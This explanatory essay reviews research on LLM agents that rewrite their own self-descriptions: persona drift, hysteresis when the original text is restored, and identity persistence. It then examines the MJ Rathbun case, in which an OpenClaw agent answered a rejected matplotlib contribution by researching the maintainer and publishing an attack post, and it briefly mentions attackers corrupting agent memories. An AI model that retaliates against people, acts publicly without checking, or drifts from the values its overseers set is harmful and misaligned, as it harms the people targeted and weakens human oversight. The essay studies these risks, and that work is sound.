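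More profiles changed where water was cheapest. If hardship drove the revisions, one would expect the opposite. A likely explanation is that agents in harsher conditions died before they could revise their profiles. An agent has to survive long enough to build up the memories that trigger a reflection, and the ruthless agents in the mildest condition didn't change their boundaries until tick 68. A harsher desert might therefore put more pressure on agents to change and still produce fewer revisions.

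The ruthless agents gained nine boundaries, but this is not clear evidence of a return towards trained character, because a boundary can be about anything. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, and Ng and colleagues expected ruthless characters to add rules protecting others more often than helpful characters added harmful ones. After they merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest by content, the ruthless group had a net gain of only one rule protecting other people. Mire added five boundaries, but four were about himself or had no moral content.

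A single rule is weak evidence for any pull from training. The experiment also had no control condition without personas, so it can't show how many such rules Haiku would write in this desert anyway. Even a larger pattern might come from the story or the side-by-side profiles.

#### Changing how often agents reflect

In a second study, Ng and colleagues varied the reflection threshold and kept the water cost at two units per tick. They ran each threshold once, for 40 ticks.

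| Reflection threshold | Revisions | Average tick of first revision | Ruthless agents' net gain in rules protecting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | +2 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | +2 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 0 |

Agents revised earlier and more often when the threshold was lower, as expected given that they had more chances to reflect. The paper's abstract adds that the direction of drift stayed the same, but this claim rests on a net total of four boundaries at two thresholds. The discussion concludes more cautiously that the data don't establish whether the content of revisions depends on the threshold.

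Only eight of the 75 agent trajectories in this study included a revision, and each of those agents revised its profile once. The study therefore shows when agents first revise their profiles, but not whether the text settles, wanders or keeps moving over repeated revisions. In the toy model, even ten revisions weren't enough to tell apart agents with very different resting points.

The measure also counts a cosmetic addition and the reversal of a core commitment as one change each, and it can count a paraphrase as a new boundary. A single person manually corrected the automatic categories. In the pilot, logging was incomplete, and data from one condition could overlap with the setup of the next. The team fixed the overlap before the threshold study.

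MICROVERSE records every action, so researchers could in principle check whether an agent that adds "I will not steal" then steals less. Ng and colleagues report only on how the text drifts, and haven't yet tested whether revised text predicts conduct inside or outside the simulation.

### Six models that rewrite their own prompts

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied much longer series of revisions. Six models from 2024 and 2025 were given tools to rewrite their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself. It could then save the draft as the next version, discard it, or declare that it had finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal. In others it had to make itself happier, or make itself better, with the meaning of "better" left to the model.

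Each model did three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54. Runs were usually limited to 20 versions, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101.

For the runs about becoming better, Stroganov also tested whether new versions improved the model's answers. The same model answered a question under the old prompt and the new one, then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which answer. A preference counted only if the model picked the same answer after the order was swapped. The last column of the table gives the number of wins for the newer prompt, wins for the older prompt, and comparisons with no reliable winner.

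| Model | Runs in which it declared it had finished | Typical course | Newer / older / no reliable winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | Wrote a short prompt and stopped | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | Wrote a short prompt and stopped | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | Added items to a list of values | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | Added more and more text | 3 / 8 / 7 |
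| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | Replaced one persona with another | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | Reworded the same outline | 0 / 0 / 20 |

GPT-4o's revisions came closest to random wandering. About 30% of the distinct words in each version were new, while the length stayed at around 200 to 300 words. In one revision, the model kept an eight-part outline, changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", and called this a "remarkable evolution". In all 20 comparisons of consecutive versions, drawn from across the 101 versions, the model couldn't reliably tell the new version's answers from the old one's, so its behavior didn't detectably change from one version to the next even though the text drifted a long way. Stroganov didn't compare early prompts directly with late ones, so small changes could have added up.

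GPT-5.1 changed more steadily. When its task was to become happier, it kept adding lines that gave it permission to feel good, such as "It is okay to plainly like how you work." Its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800, and it never declared itself finished. With no assigned goal, it stopped within five versions in all three runs. The happiness runs resemble the toy model's constant pressure, since the instruction to be happier was repeated in every round. The pattern holds roughly across the six models, which finished 15 of 18 runs with no goal, 9 of 18 with the happiness goal and 7 of 18 with the improvement goal. But Grok-4 finished all three of its happiness runs, so the same instruction doesn't affect every model equally.

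In one happiness run, Gemini cycled through several personas, which a single-trait model of drift can't represent. It named itself the Weaver, then decided that a tapestry is dead because it doesn't grow, and became the Gardener. The Gardener had too much responsibility, so it became the Resonator. These personas returned every four or five versions. Someone who compared two versions of the Gardener would have concluded that little had changed, although Gemini had rewritten its whole character several times in between.

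The Claude models stopped early, usually within three versions. Opus discarded about 72% of its drafts and Sonnet 68%, compared with less than 4% for GPT-4o. In the toy model, every agent keeps revising at the same rate, but here the rate seems to depend heavily on the language model. Stopping after two versions also doesn't show that the text had stabilized, because a third or fourth revision might still have changed it.

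Models that stopped revising their prompts had sometimes already removed parts of them. Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight, losing the words about helpfulness and uncertainty: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped at least one of the four main groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty).

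#### How close the results stayed to training

Stroganov also compared the value words in the final prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, their overlap averaged 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models. The five models that were still available also listed their values without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own list than to another model's.

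This suggests that training influences what a model writes about itself, although the gap between 0.59 and 0.48 is modest. It is weaker evidence about whether training can undo an assigned character, because these runs started from an empty prompt. A model with nothing else to go on will naturally write down the values it already tends to express. No model set itself a harmful goal in the runs that didn't assign one, but the models had no reason to do so.

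The experiment also gave the models no users, jobs or events to remember apart from their own test conversations and the notes they left for the next version. Each condition had only three runs, so a different outcome in one run would change a model's completion rate by 33 percentage points.

### Coding agents with fixed and editable values

Only one of these experiments compared read-only and editable text, and it used coding agents. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. The agent kept its code and notes between sessions, but not its conversation. At the start of each session, it read a short statement of values, which guided its choice of what to change next.

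The statements drew on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The "openness" statement told the agent to prefer a bold transformation to a safe, incremental tweak. The "conservation" statement favoured proven approaches over novel ones. Neither mentioned the task, a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon that meets certain constraints.

When the values were read-only, they clearly affected the agents' behavior. Every agent with the openness statement moved to a more flexible search method, while every agent with the conservation statement kept searching column by column. Both methods were legitimate, so the agents differed in their priorities, well beyond tone. The openness agents also scored higher.

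In a follow-up, the agents could edit their values in every session and carry the changes forward. Each figure below is the average final score of ten runs.

| Starting values | Read-only | Editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between openness and conservation shrank from about 60,000 points to 20,000. Both changes were statistically significant. Agents that started with no values, with irrelevant text or with either of two other value statements showed no detectable change.

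The toy model predicts this kind of convergence. Two agents with the same trained default and the same pressure have the same resting point, so their texts approach each other wherever they started. But the scores can't distinguish a return to Claude's default behavior from the agents learning similar lessons from the task about what works. Either could explain why openness and conservation moved towards the score of the agents with no values.

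The revised statements support the second explanation to some extent. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that most became highly specific to the task, and that the statements tended to grow to several times their original length. An agent that starts with "prefer the bold transformation" and adds a page of advice on polygons hasn't necessarily become less bold, since the original line may just have less influence on what it does. A score measures how well the program works, so it only indirectly measures the character of the agent that wrote it.

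The effect of the values also depended on the model. With read-only text, the openness statement still led to higher scores than the conservation statement on Sonnet, but the two were about level on Haiku. Haiku's scores also barely improved from one session to the next. It may have followed the statements less closely, or it may not have been good enough at the task for its approach to matter. Ng and colleagues ran all their desert agents on a Haiku model, which is another reason not to assume that the agents' new boundaries changed their behavior.

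### Why the experiments disagree about settling

The results conflict most clearly over Claude. In Stroganov's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a short list of values and stopped, usually within three versions. In the coding experiment, Claude Opus 5 kept adding to its values until they were several times as long. Opus 5 is a newer model, but the situations also differed. Stroganov's models could declare themselves finished and had no work to learn from, while every coding session gave the agent new results to record.

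If experience explains the difference, a self-description that seems stable in a test without real tasks could start changing again once the agent has work to do. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same starting text, with and without a stream of real tasks, and keeping a read-only copy for comparison. For Pip, the test would need to run well past the first ten revisions and track both the text about asking in its persona block and how often it asks Ruth before sending an email.

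## Whether restoring the text restores the behaviour

Suppose an engineer at the theatre notices in December that Pip no longer asks anyone before it sends an email. She restores the January version of its persona block from a saved copy. (MICROVERSE keeps the original of every profile, but overwriting a Letta block may leave no copy of the old text.) At the next model call, the line about double-checking is back in the context window, but Pip may still send emails without asking.

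Write *s*₀ and *s*₁ for the self-description in January and December, and *x*₀ and *x*₁ for everything else the model reads in those months. Pip's conduct was F(*w*, *s*₀, *x*₀) in January and F(*w*, *s*₁, *x*₁) in December. Restoring the text produces a combination that neither month had:

F(*w*, *s*₀, *x*₁)

By December, *x*₁ includes notes that Pip wrote while it described itself as fast, such as "Ruth doesn't want to see drafts", and records of forty reminders that Pip sent without asking a question. The model reads these along with the restored line and may treat them as the better guide to the job.

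The restored text may not last either, because the memories that led Pip to rewrite it are still there at the next reflection. In the toy model of drift, restoring the text changes only its starting point, so under the same pressure it would drift to the same end point again.

The model stores nothing between calls, so if the engineer restored *x*₀ as well as *s*₀, it would receive exactly what it received in January and would behave as it did then, apart from chance. Any change in behaviour that remains once the edited text is gone must therefore be stored somewhere else. It could be in the agent's notes, in other files or in the habits of the people around it. Ruth, for example, has got used to an assistant that asks nothing. If a developer has trained the model further on its own transcripts, the change could also be in the weights.

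### Hysteresis and the ratchet

Hysteresis is the share of a behavioural change that remains after someone restores the self-description. The term comes from physics, where iron stays partly magnetised after the magnetic field is gone. A value of 0 means the original behaviour has returned completely, and 1 means restoring the text made no difference.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) uses a different measure, the area between the paths a simulated mood takes as it falls and recovers. The area was 21.19 for the agent with the most inertia, 4.36 for one with simple persistence, and necessarily zero for one with no stored state, since it can't carry its past forward.

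Tallam calls the problem a ratchet. An edit to the self-description changes what the agent notices and stores, so the longer a correction takes, the more of the change has spread to places that the correction doesn't reach. Each of the five layers in Tallam's framework gets a "governance load", a score for how hard it is to keep under control:

load = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

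Each quantity on the right runs from 0 to 1. Self-narrative, the layer that includes the self-description, changes fastest but scores only 0.02, because anyone can read and restore it. Memory scores 0.61 and weight changes score 0.90, while the two training layers score below 0.1.

Tallam chose the inputs to these scores to illustrate how the formula behaves and didn't measure them in any system, and the ranking depends heavily on them. The self-narrative layer has a reversibility of 0.95, which is reasonable for the text, but a lower figure might be fairer if the text's effects on conduct are as hard to undo as the ratchet argument implies. At 0.35, the reversibility Tallam gives memory, the self-narrative layer's load would be about thirteen times as high. Experiments are needed to test whether that is realistic, and Tallam ran two.

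### An adviser whose users wanted speed

Tallam first tested GPT-4.1 mini as an adviser on five workplace problems, each with incomplete information. In one, a security patch seemed to fix a serious flaw, but a large customer's software had broken during earlier emergency updates. The others concerned an odd payment request, a possible data breach, a vague contract clause and a lightly tested software fix.

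The original self-description called the agent "careful, thorough, and uncertainty-aware" and told it to prefer clarifying questions when the stakes were meaningful. The edited version called it concise, decisive and action-oriented, and told it to keep caveats to a minimum. To build up memories, Tallam sent the edited agent a series of user messages, and the scaffold decided whether to store each exchange. Tallam then restored the original text and kept the memories.

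GPT-4.1 rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. The main scale, trait strength, measured how closely an answer resembled the concise, decisive style of the edited text.

| Condition | Trait strength | Action bias | Thoroughness | Match with the current text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, no memories (control) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited text, no memories | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
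| Edited text and memories | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original text restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edited text and the memories together raised trait strength from 2.0 to 7.0, a change of 5.0 points. After the restoration it was still 3.4 points above the control. The hysteresis ratio is the second number divided by the first:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

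By this measure, about two-thirds of the change survived. On the other scales, the same calculation gives 0.65 for action bias and 0.94 for thoroughness, so restoring the text reversed almost none of the change in thoroughness.

The figure of 0.68 is also imprecise. A score of 7.0 is the top of the scale, so the judge could not have recorded a further increase when memories were added to the edited text. If there was one, the true change was larger than 5.0 points and the surviving share was smaller than 0.68. All the averages are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each task was answered only once. In that case, a single unusual answer could noticeably change the ratio.

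The content of the memories is a bigger difficulty. Tallam's appendix lists the user's five messages, and in each the user asked for speed or fewer caveats. In one, the user asked the agent to remember that the team valued a quick first answer over a complete one. An agent that reads this before giving advice might answer briefly simply because it knows what the user wants, even if nobody had ever edited its self-description.

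The control had no memories, so the experiment can't show whether the edit itself had a lasting effect. Tallam would have needed a fifth condition, in which an agent kept the original text throughout, received the same five messages and stored them. If that agent had also scored about 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect, and the whole difference from the control would have come from the user's requests. If it had scored 3, the edit would have mattered, perhaps because an agent that describes itself as decisive stores such requests more readily or words them more strongly.

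An owner who restores a cautious SOUL.md and expects cautious advice could be disappointed, whatever the reason. Answers in the restored condition scored 3.6 for how well they matched the text then in force, compared with 7.0 in every other condition. The experiment gives good reason to think that stored requests can outweigh a self-description, at least for one small model on five tasks, but much less reason to think that a past edit has lasting effects of its own.

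### Fifty unrelated notes

In April 2026, Tallam ran a pilot without the judge or the requests for speed. It tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten security and operations tasks under the same four conditions, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 240 answers. Each self-description was only two sentences long, and the edit again replaced an acknowledgement of uncertainty with directness.

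The memories were a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers about software. Tallam wrote them in advance, and none concerned the test tasks or the agent's character.

Software converted each answer and the control's answer to the same task into vectors that represent their meaning. It measured the distance between them as one minus the cosine of the angle, so 0 means the same direction. The hysteresis ratio was the distance after restoration divided by the distance with the edited text and memories. Averaged over the 30 pairs of run and task, it was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini (95% interval 0.72 to 0.85) and 0.80 for Haiku (0.74 to 0.85). Both intervals were well above the threshold of 0.30 that Tallam had set two days before the run.

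A second measure, which counted the character changes needed to turn one answer into the other, gave ratios above 0.9. Tallam gives this measure less weight because it is sensitive to length, and the answers varied greatly in length.

| | Control | Edited text | Edited text and memories | Text restored, memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini: distance from control | 0 | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 |
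| Haiku 4.5: distance from control | 0 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4o mini: average length in characters | 1,580 | 508 | 318 | 575 |
| Haiku 4.5: average length in characters | 1,726 | 1,530 | 818 | 1,143 |

With GPT-4o mini, the restored condition was about as far from the control as the edited text alone, and with Haiku it was slightly farther. This suggests another reading of the high ratios, which seem to confirm the earlier result. Tallam acknowledges that almost any change to the context might move the answers by this much, and that the pilot can't separate such an effect from hysteresis.

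The 50 items were the same whatever the self-description, and the model kept nothing between calls. As Tallam describes the setup, the input in the restored condition was therefore the original text plus 50 notes, with no trace of an edit. An agent with the same notes and no history of edits would have received the same input. So I think the pilot measured what happens when someone adds 50 short technical answers to a careful agent's context. The agent's answers changed. They also got shorter, as one would expect after the model had read 50 short examples.

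The distance also doesn't show how an answer differs from the control. A rasher answer and one that mentions different precautions can be equally far from it, so a ratio of 0.78 doesn't mean that 78% of the decisiveness remained. The control's distance is zero only because Tallam compared each control answer with itself. A second run of the same prompt could have produced a somewhat different answer, so some of the distance in every other condition may be variation between runs.

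### What a decisive test would need

Tallam has planned a larger study, with three models, three kinds of task and 2,700 answers. It adds two conditions to the original four. One restores the text and clears the memories, and the other replaces the memories with neutral filler of the same length. The second condition should show whether the content of the memories matters or only their length.

Clearing the memories will show less because, as Tallam points out, it makes the input identical to the control's, so the answers should match almost automatically. If the memories are again a fixed set, the study could show that they influence the answers, but still not that the edit did. Neither the study's results nor a direct replication of the earlier experiments seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

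A test of hysteresis in the strict sense would compare two agents with the same users and the same tasks. One would keep the original text throughout. The other would work under the edited text for a while and then get the original back. Both would write their own memories. If *x*₀ now stands for the memories of the first agent and *x*₁ for those of the second, the ratio would be

[F(*w*, *s*₀, *x*₁) − F(*w*, *s*₀, *x*₀)] / [F(*w*, *s*₁, *x*₁) − F(*w*, *s*₀, *x*₀)]

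In Tallam's experiments *x*₀ was empty, so the top line contained the full effect of having memories.

Neither experiment involved an agent that edits itself. Tallam wrote both versions of the text and decided when to switch them, so the results concern how text and memory influence behaviour. An agent that rewrites its own description might behave differently after the old text is restored. It might remember why it made the edit and see the restored text as a mistake to correct. It might also have edited the text to match what it was already doing, in which case the old text would have had little influence on its behaviour even before the edit.

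### When restoring the text works

Fraile Navarro tested restoring the text with Paul, the agent whose persona had dropped out of its prompt. In ten sessions, he put the persona back just before the user's greeting and left the conversation history unchanged, and the agent answered as Paul in all ten. In five other sessions, the agent treated Paul as somebody else on one turn, then spoke as Paul on the next after the software had restored the text. When the user instead contradicted the agent without restoring the persona, ordinary conversation resumed in only 13 of 37 sessions.

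Paul's case appears to show zero hysteresis, though his persona had only gone missing and nobody had replaced it with an opposite one. The history contained routine checks and earlier conversation, with no instructions to be someone else, and the test checked which name the agent used. Tallam's first experiment set the restored text against memories containing requests for the opposite. The two results are compatible if a restored self-description takes effect wherever nothing in the context opposes it.

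Research on conversations supports the idea that models have trouble disregarding opposing content. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions after a conversation had pressed them towards a wrong answer. When the researchers shuffled the options, the models still chose that answer 55% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another. They chose its old letter no more often than chance, so the answer's content was still influencing them.

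*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that earlier behaviour in a conversation carries over into later replies, most strongly for refusals, and that the effect disappears when the conversation is inconsistent. If memories work the same way, forty identical records of fast work would influence a restored Pip more than a mixture of fast and careful ones. Neither study tested self-descriptions, so this is a guess.

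*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to the engineer's situation. Its benchmark gives an agent an identity with a name, a mission and ranked values, makes an authorised temporary change, restores the original and then asks questions. Three versions of GPT-5.6 scored between 52% and 89% on the category that covers updates and restorations. That category also tests whether the agent accepts valid changes and rejects invalid ones, so the scores don't isolate recovery. Each question started a fresh conversation, so the agents had no dialogue from the changed period that could interfere with recovery. A language model graded the answers, and when another model regraded half of the benchmark's answers, the average score fell by 12.5 points.

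### Having an identity in store and acting on it

A restored agent may correctly answer every question about who it is and still act out of character. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) gives a formal account of how this can happen. Tallam, who cites the paper under the name Schneider, draws on it to argue that an agent may keep the right self-description, memories and commitments without all of them operating when it makes an important decision.

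Perrier and Bennett divide an identity into ingredients, such as a name, a role and a constraint. An ingredient is stored if it exists anywhere in the system. It is active only if it is in a form that can affect the model's next output. For example, a privacy rule in a database is stored, and it becomes active when the software loads it into the context window.

They then look at a stretch of consecutive steps, where a step might be a model call or a search. "Occurrence" means that each ingredient is active at some step in the stretch. "Co-instantiation" means that all of them are active at the same step. The second implies the first, but the reverse doesn't hold. If ◇ stands for "at some step in the stretch", then

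◇(*p* and *q*) implies ◇*p* and ◇*q*

while ◇*p* and ◇*q* together don't imply ◇(*p* and *q*).

Suppose Pip's rule about checking is active at every even-numbered step, and the fact that a sent email can't be recalled is active at every odd-numbered step. Both are active at some point in any two consecutive steps, so an examiner who asks about each separately, at the right moment, gets two correct answers. But they are never active together when the model decides whether to send an email.

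An agent's weak persistence is the share of stretches in which every ingredient occurs, and its strong persistence is the share in which all of them are active together. Pip would score 1 for weak persistence and 0 for strong. Perrier and Bennett argue that safety constraints need strong persistence when the agent acts, while most tests of identity measure weak persistence.

Fetching more memories can make matters worse. In one proof, an agent starts with a compact block of text containing its whole identity. A search then adds long passages to the same limited window and pushes part of the block out. Letta inserts its persona block at every call, so that block is fairly safe from this. Text the agent keeps in an archive is at greater risk, and it might include the reason behind a rule.

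The distinction fits Tallam's first experiment less well than Tallam suggests. The restored text was in the prompt when the model gave its advice, so it was active by Perrier and Bennett's definition. But the prompt also contained requests for speed, and the model mostly followed those. An identity's parts must be active together to govern a decision, but that isn't enough if other text conflicts with them.

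Restoring the text also does not guarantee that the model will use all of it. In Zhao and Zhao's benchmark, the software loaded the full identity at the start of every session. When asked directly which identity they descended from, the agents gave the right name in all 48 cases. But only one of 48 self-portraits included the name when the agents were asked more generally who they were and where they came from. In a follow-up with eight identities, naming the required details in the question raised the number of portraits that contained three key identifiers from none to seven. The agents had the facts each time, but which ones they used depended on how the question was worded. These were descriptions rather than decisions, and leaving out an ancestor's name is harmless, but an agent could fail to use a rule about checking in the same way.

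### How much has to be put back

Perrier and Bennett also define a score for recovery. Let *D* be the set of ingredients that differ from the original identity, and let *P* be the set that a given correction is able to change. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, recovery can't exceed

|*P* ∩ *D*| / |*D*|

which is the share of the changed ingredients that the correction can reach. They prove this for corrections made by prompting, but the same reasoning applies to a restored file.

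By December, Pip might differ from January in three ways: its persona block has a new line, its notes contain "Ruth doesn't want to see drafts", and a file of operating instructions gives it standing permission to send reminders. Restoring the persona block reverses only one of these changes, so recovery is at most a third, even if Pip says it is its old self again. But this score weights every change equally and doesn't directly measure behaviour. Pip's behaviour could return completely if the persona line was the only change that influenced the model, or it might not change at all if the standing permission outweighed everything else.

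The engineer can find out which it is by running two copies of the agent. She could give both the restored text, but remove the notes written since the edit from the second copy, then ask each to send the same reminder to a test list. If only the second copy asks which list to use, the notes are the cause, and she can remove them from the first copy a few at a time until it asks too. Wiping everything since January would be quicker, but Pip would also forget who had asked to come off the mailing list.

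## Who wrote the self-description: the MJ Rathbun case

Before the engineer removes a line from Pip's persona block, she needs to know who wrote it. If Pip's boss, Ruth, typed "I act fast and fix mistakes afterwards", the line is an instruction, and deleting it overrules Ruth. If Pip added it after one complaint, it is a conclusion that may be mistaken. The engineer can't tell which from the block, because the wording is the same either way and the block has no field for an author.

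### The possible authors of a line

At least six parties can put a line into an agent's self-description.

| Author | How the line gets in | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | In the template or the first version of the text | The template, if someone kept it |
| User | By typing it into the file | A changed file with no matching tool call |
| The agent | By editing its own text | A tool call in the agent's history |
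| A background agent | By revising the text while the main agent is idle | A tool call in the background agent's history |
| Another agent | By editing a block that both agents share | A tool call in the other agent's history |
| An outsider | By writing something that the agent reads and adopts | The agent's own tool call |

An outsider can influence an agent's self-description without intending to. On Moltbook, an agent called AI-Noon, whose owner uses it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, posts in the manner of a Muslim jurist. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes a second agent, Eudaemon, that seems to have picked up the concept of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from AI-Noon and made it central to its philosophy. If Eudaemon wrote the idea into its self-description file, the file's history would show Eudaemon as the author. Outsiders can also tamper deliberately, and Wilson and colleagues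 cite research in which attackers corrupted an agent's stored memories.

A line can also have more than one author. Ruth might tell Pip to be bolder and leave the wording to Pip. The edit would then look like Pip's own idea to anyone who saw the tool call but not Ruth's message.

A sentence that begins with "I" could come from any of the six. A developer wrote "My name is Sam, the all-knowing sentient AI" for Letta's sample block, and Ruth could write "I act fast" on Pip's behalf. A sentence that says "you" can also come from the agent. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md addresses the agent as "you", so an agent that adds a line will probably do the same. Asking the agent may not help, because it reads the file afresh in each session. Unless its notes or history mention the edit, it can't tell where the line came from any better than another reader can.

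It is easier to tell who wrote a self-description when the agent keeps its additions separate. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an OpenClaw user found that his agent's SOUL.md was mostly the stock text, plus a short section of things the agent had learned. Anyone with a copy of the template could tell the two apart. MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md, the best-known of 2026, had no such division, and people have argued about who wrote it since its owner released it.

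### A rejected change to matplotlib

The file belonged to MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that an anonymous operator set up around the beginning of February 2026. When the operator came forward, they said they had run it for "the last two weeks or so", according to Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*.

The operator described the project as a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They gave it a sandboxed machine and its own accounts, and switched it between models from several companies. They told it to find bugs, submit fixes, schedule its own reminders and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on GitHub, the site where it submitted code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". These details come from the operator's statement,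 which Shambaugh, the man the agent attacked, quotes in his four-part blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He had written up a small possible speed improvement as a task for beginners, labelled "Good first issue", as Willison (2026) notes in *12th February 2026*. MJ Rathbun submitted a solution that replaced one array function with another in three places. By the agent's measurements, this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

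Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code. Shambaugh explains that he had spent longer preparing the task for a newcomer to learn from than he would have spent making the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on which machine ran the code to be worth having.

The agent then went through Shambaugh's GitHub record and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speedup from him. It published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and gatekeeping, and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. In its own account of the day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent filed this work under "Counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among its lessons.

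The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. According to the operator, their only response to the agent's reports of criticism was "you should act more professional". They let it run for six more days, then came forward anonymously and released its SOUL.md.

### The published file and the default

Wilson and colleagues reprint the default SOUL.md from an April 2026 version of OpenClaw. The February template may have differed slightly, but the comparison shows what somebody had added and removed.

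| Subject | Default SOUL.md | MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | The agent may disagree and have preferences | The agent should have strong opinions and stop hedging |
| Opposition | Nothing | "Don't stand down", and don't let humans or AI bully you |
| Free speech | Nothing | Always support it |
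| Public actions | Be careful, and ask first when in doubt | Nothing |
| Access to the user's life | Behave like a guest | Nothing |
| Limits | Rules on privacy, unfinished replies and group chats | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |
| Changes to the file | Tell the user | Tell the user |

Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. He thought it was easy to see how an agent with these instructions could write such a post. Another blogger he quotes suspected the lines about being a god and championing free speech.

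The lines missing from MJ Rathbun's file may matter as much as the lines in it. The default text includes an instruction to ask before acting publicly when in doubt. The file had no such instruction, and the operator kept telling the agent not to ask. The operator had also told it to blog about its dealings on GitHub, so posting about the rejection was part of its job, although attacking the maintainer was not.

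The file did contain a rule against what the agent did, "Don't be an asshole", under the heading "The Only Real Rule". But that rule is general, and models follow specific instructions more reliably. "Don't stand down" is more specific and closely fits the situation of having a contribution rejected. Still, nobody has published a test of the same model with and without these lines. In the notation used above, the weights *w* are unknown, most of the context *x* is missing, and the self-description *s* is undated.

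It is uncertain whether "Don't stand down" was in SOUL.md before the attack. The operator released the file about six days afterward and couldn't say when the line first appeared. The line closely resembles "Fight back", the lesson the agent drew on the day of the attack. Because the file invited the agent to update it, the agent could have added the line after the attack. There is no sign that this happened, but without an earlier copy nobody can rule it out.

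### Was the agent acting on its own?

Shambaugh's personal estimate is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack with minimal involvement from its operator, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. He lists evidence for each possibility.

Much of the case for autonomy rests on the timing. Shambaugh found from the agent's GitHub records that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for a person working by hand. The apology and the lack of further attacks don't fit someone trying to provoke people. But the regular activity shows only that software was running, and the operator could have ordered the attack with one message on Tuesday night without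 interrupting that activity.

Writing style helps distinguish the agent's text from its operator's. The agent's posts have many of the usual marks of machine-written prose and use straight apostrophes. The operator's statement rambles, contains spelling mistakes, and has curly apostrophes, which suggest a word processor. This is good evidence that a model wrote the attack, but a person could have asked it to.

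The operator denied ordering it, but part of the published denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". From the context, the operator almost certainly left out a "not", but the error is unfortunate because the denial is the main testimony about what happened. The operator is anonymous, had a motive to play down their role and waited six days to speak. They could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, and Shambaugh notes that they could also have invented the SOUL.md.

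Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, a technology forum. That would give a hoaxer a financial motive, although Shambaugh thinks it was more likely the work of unconnected opportunists. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt.

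For the remaining 5%, Shambaugh points out that no agent had been known to attack anyone in this way before. He also cites a Tsinghua University estimate, probably from Li's study of human prompting on Moltbook, that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the site's activity. Shambaugh acknowledges that the figure could reflect either people prompting agents or people pretending to be agents.

### Did the agent write its own soul?

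Within the 75%, Shambaugh distinguishes two versions. In one, the operator wrote the SOUL.md more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. In the other, the agent repeatedly edited the file itself and drifted randomly, depending on where it started and what it encountered. He doesn't give separate odds for the two.

The spelling suggests that the operator wrote the self-description. "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" contain common human errors that language models rarely make. The file also included an instruction to report any changes, so the operator would have known about them if the agent obeyed.

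On the other side, the default text invites the agent to edit the file, and many of the lines read like a model wrote them. The operator claimed to have given little guidance beyond replies of five to ten words, and couldn't say when "Don't stand down" or "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. They had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that its files had gradually changed there, but didn't report seeing it happen.

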